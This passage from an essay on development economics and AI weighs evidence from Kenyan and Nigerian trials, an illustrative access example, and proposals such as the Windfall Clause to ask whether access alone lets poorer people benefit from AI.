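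At first the clinicians often ignored the assistant's most serious warnings. Penda then had colleagues coach them and tracked how they responded, and they left far fewer problems uncorrected. Penda's clinics also already had computers, electronic records and reliable enough connections, which many public clinics in Kenya lack.

### Was the doubt about access right?

Ho and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the obstacles to benefiting from AI "run much deeper than access alone". The Kenyan business trial strongly supports this claim, because free access to a carefully adapted adviser did not help the average owner and apparently hurt the weakest. The successful projects in Nigeria and Nairobi also support it, since both supplied teachers or coaches along with the AI.

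The Nigerian results are more encouraging about the cost of overcoming those obstacles. De Simone and colleagues calculate that the programme produced the equivalent of 3.2 years of ordinary schooling for every $100 spent, partly because it used a free chatbot and local staff. Even at a third of that figure, the programme would be a very good use of aid where a computer lab already exists. It would cost much more where someone first had to build the lab and connect it to electricity.

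An invented example shows how the obstacles combine. A company offers 1,000 people a free AI service. Only 400 have internet access, half of those speak a language the service handles well, and half of those 200 can tell its good advice from bad, so the offer benefits 100 people. Giving each of them a second free account would benefit nobody else, while connecting another 400 people like the first would double the number to 200. Training everyone to judge the advice would have the same effect and might cost less. A donor needs to know which obstacle is cheapest to remove, and that will differ between a village without electricity and a city where most people have phones.

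Supply still matters. COVAX could not vaccinate people with doses that rich countries had bought, however good their clinics were. Trained teachers and fast internet would not help if a few companies or states kept the best AI for themselves, or had too few chips to serve everyone.

### Much larger gains

None of this evidence comes from gains on the scale that Bostrom or O'Keefe and colleagues had in mind. The $488 billion payment in the Windfall Clause's main example is more than twice the roughly $212 billion that rich countries gave in official aid in 2024. That much money could pay for power lines and schools as well as AI, though building the lines and training the teachers would still take years.

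The trials were also too small to show what happens when everyone uses AI. If one Kenyan car wash adopts a better detergent, it may win customers from its neighbours, but if every car wash does the same, none gains that advantage. An AI tutor may help a student compete for an office job that AI later takes over. But cheap medical advice or a new drug could help millions of people without taking anything from anyone.

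The older schemes are equally uncertain guides to how the winners from AI would behave. A firm with trillions of dollars could give away far more than a vaccine maker with little harm to itself, but it would also have more to gain from escaping its promise. The seabed regime provides no evidence about which would matter more, because its members have never had any mining profits to divide.
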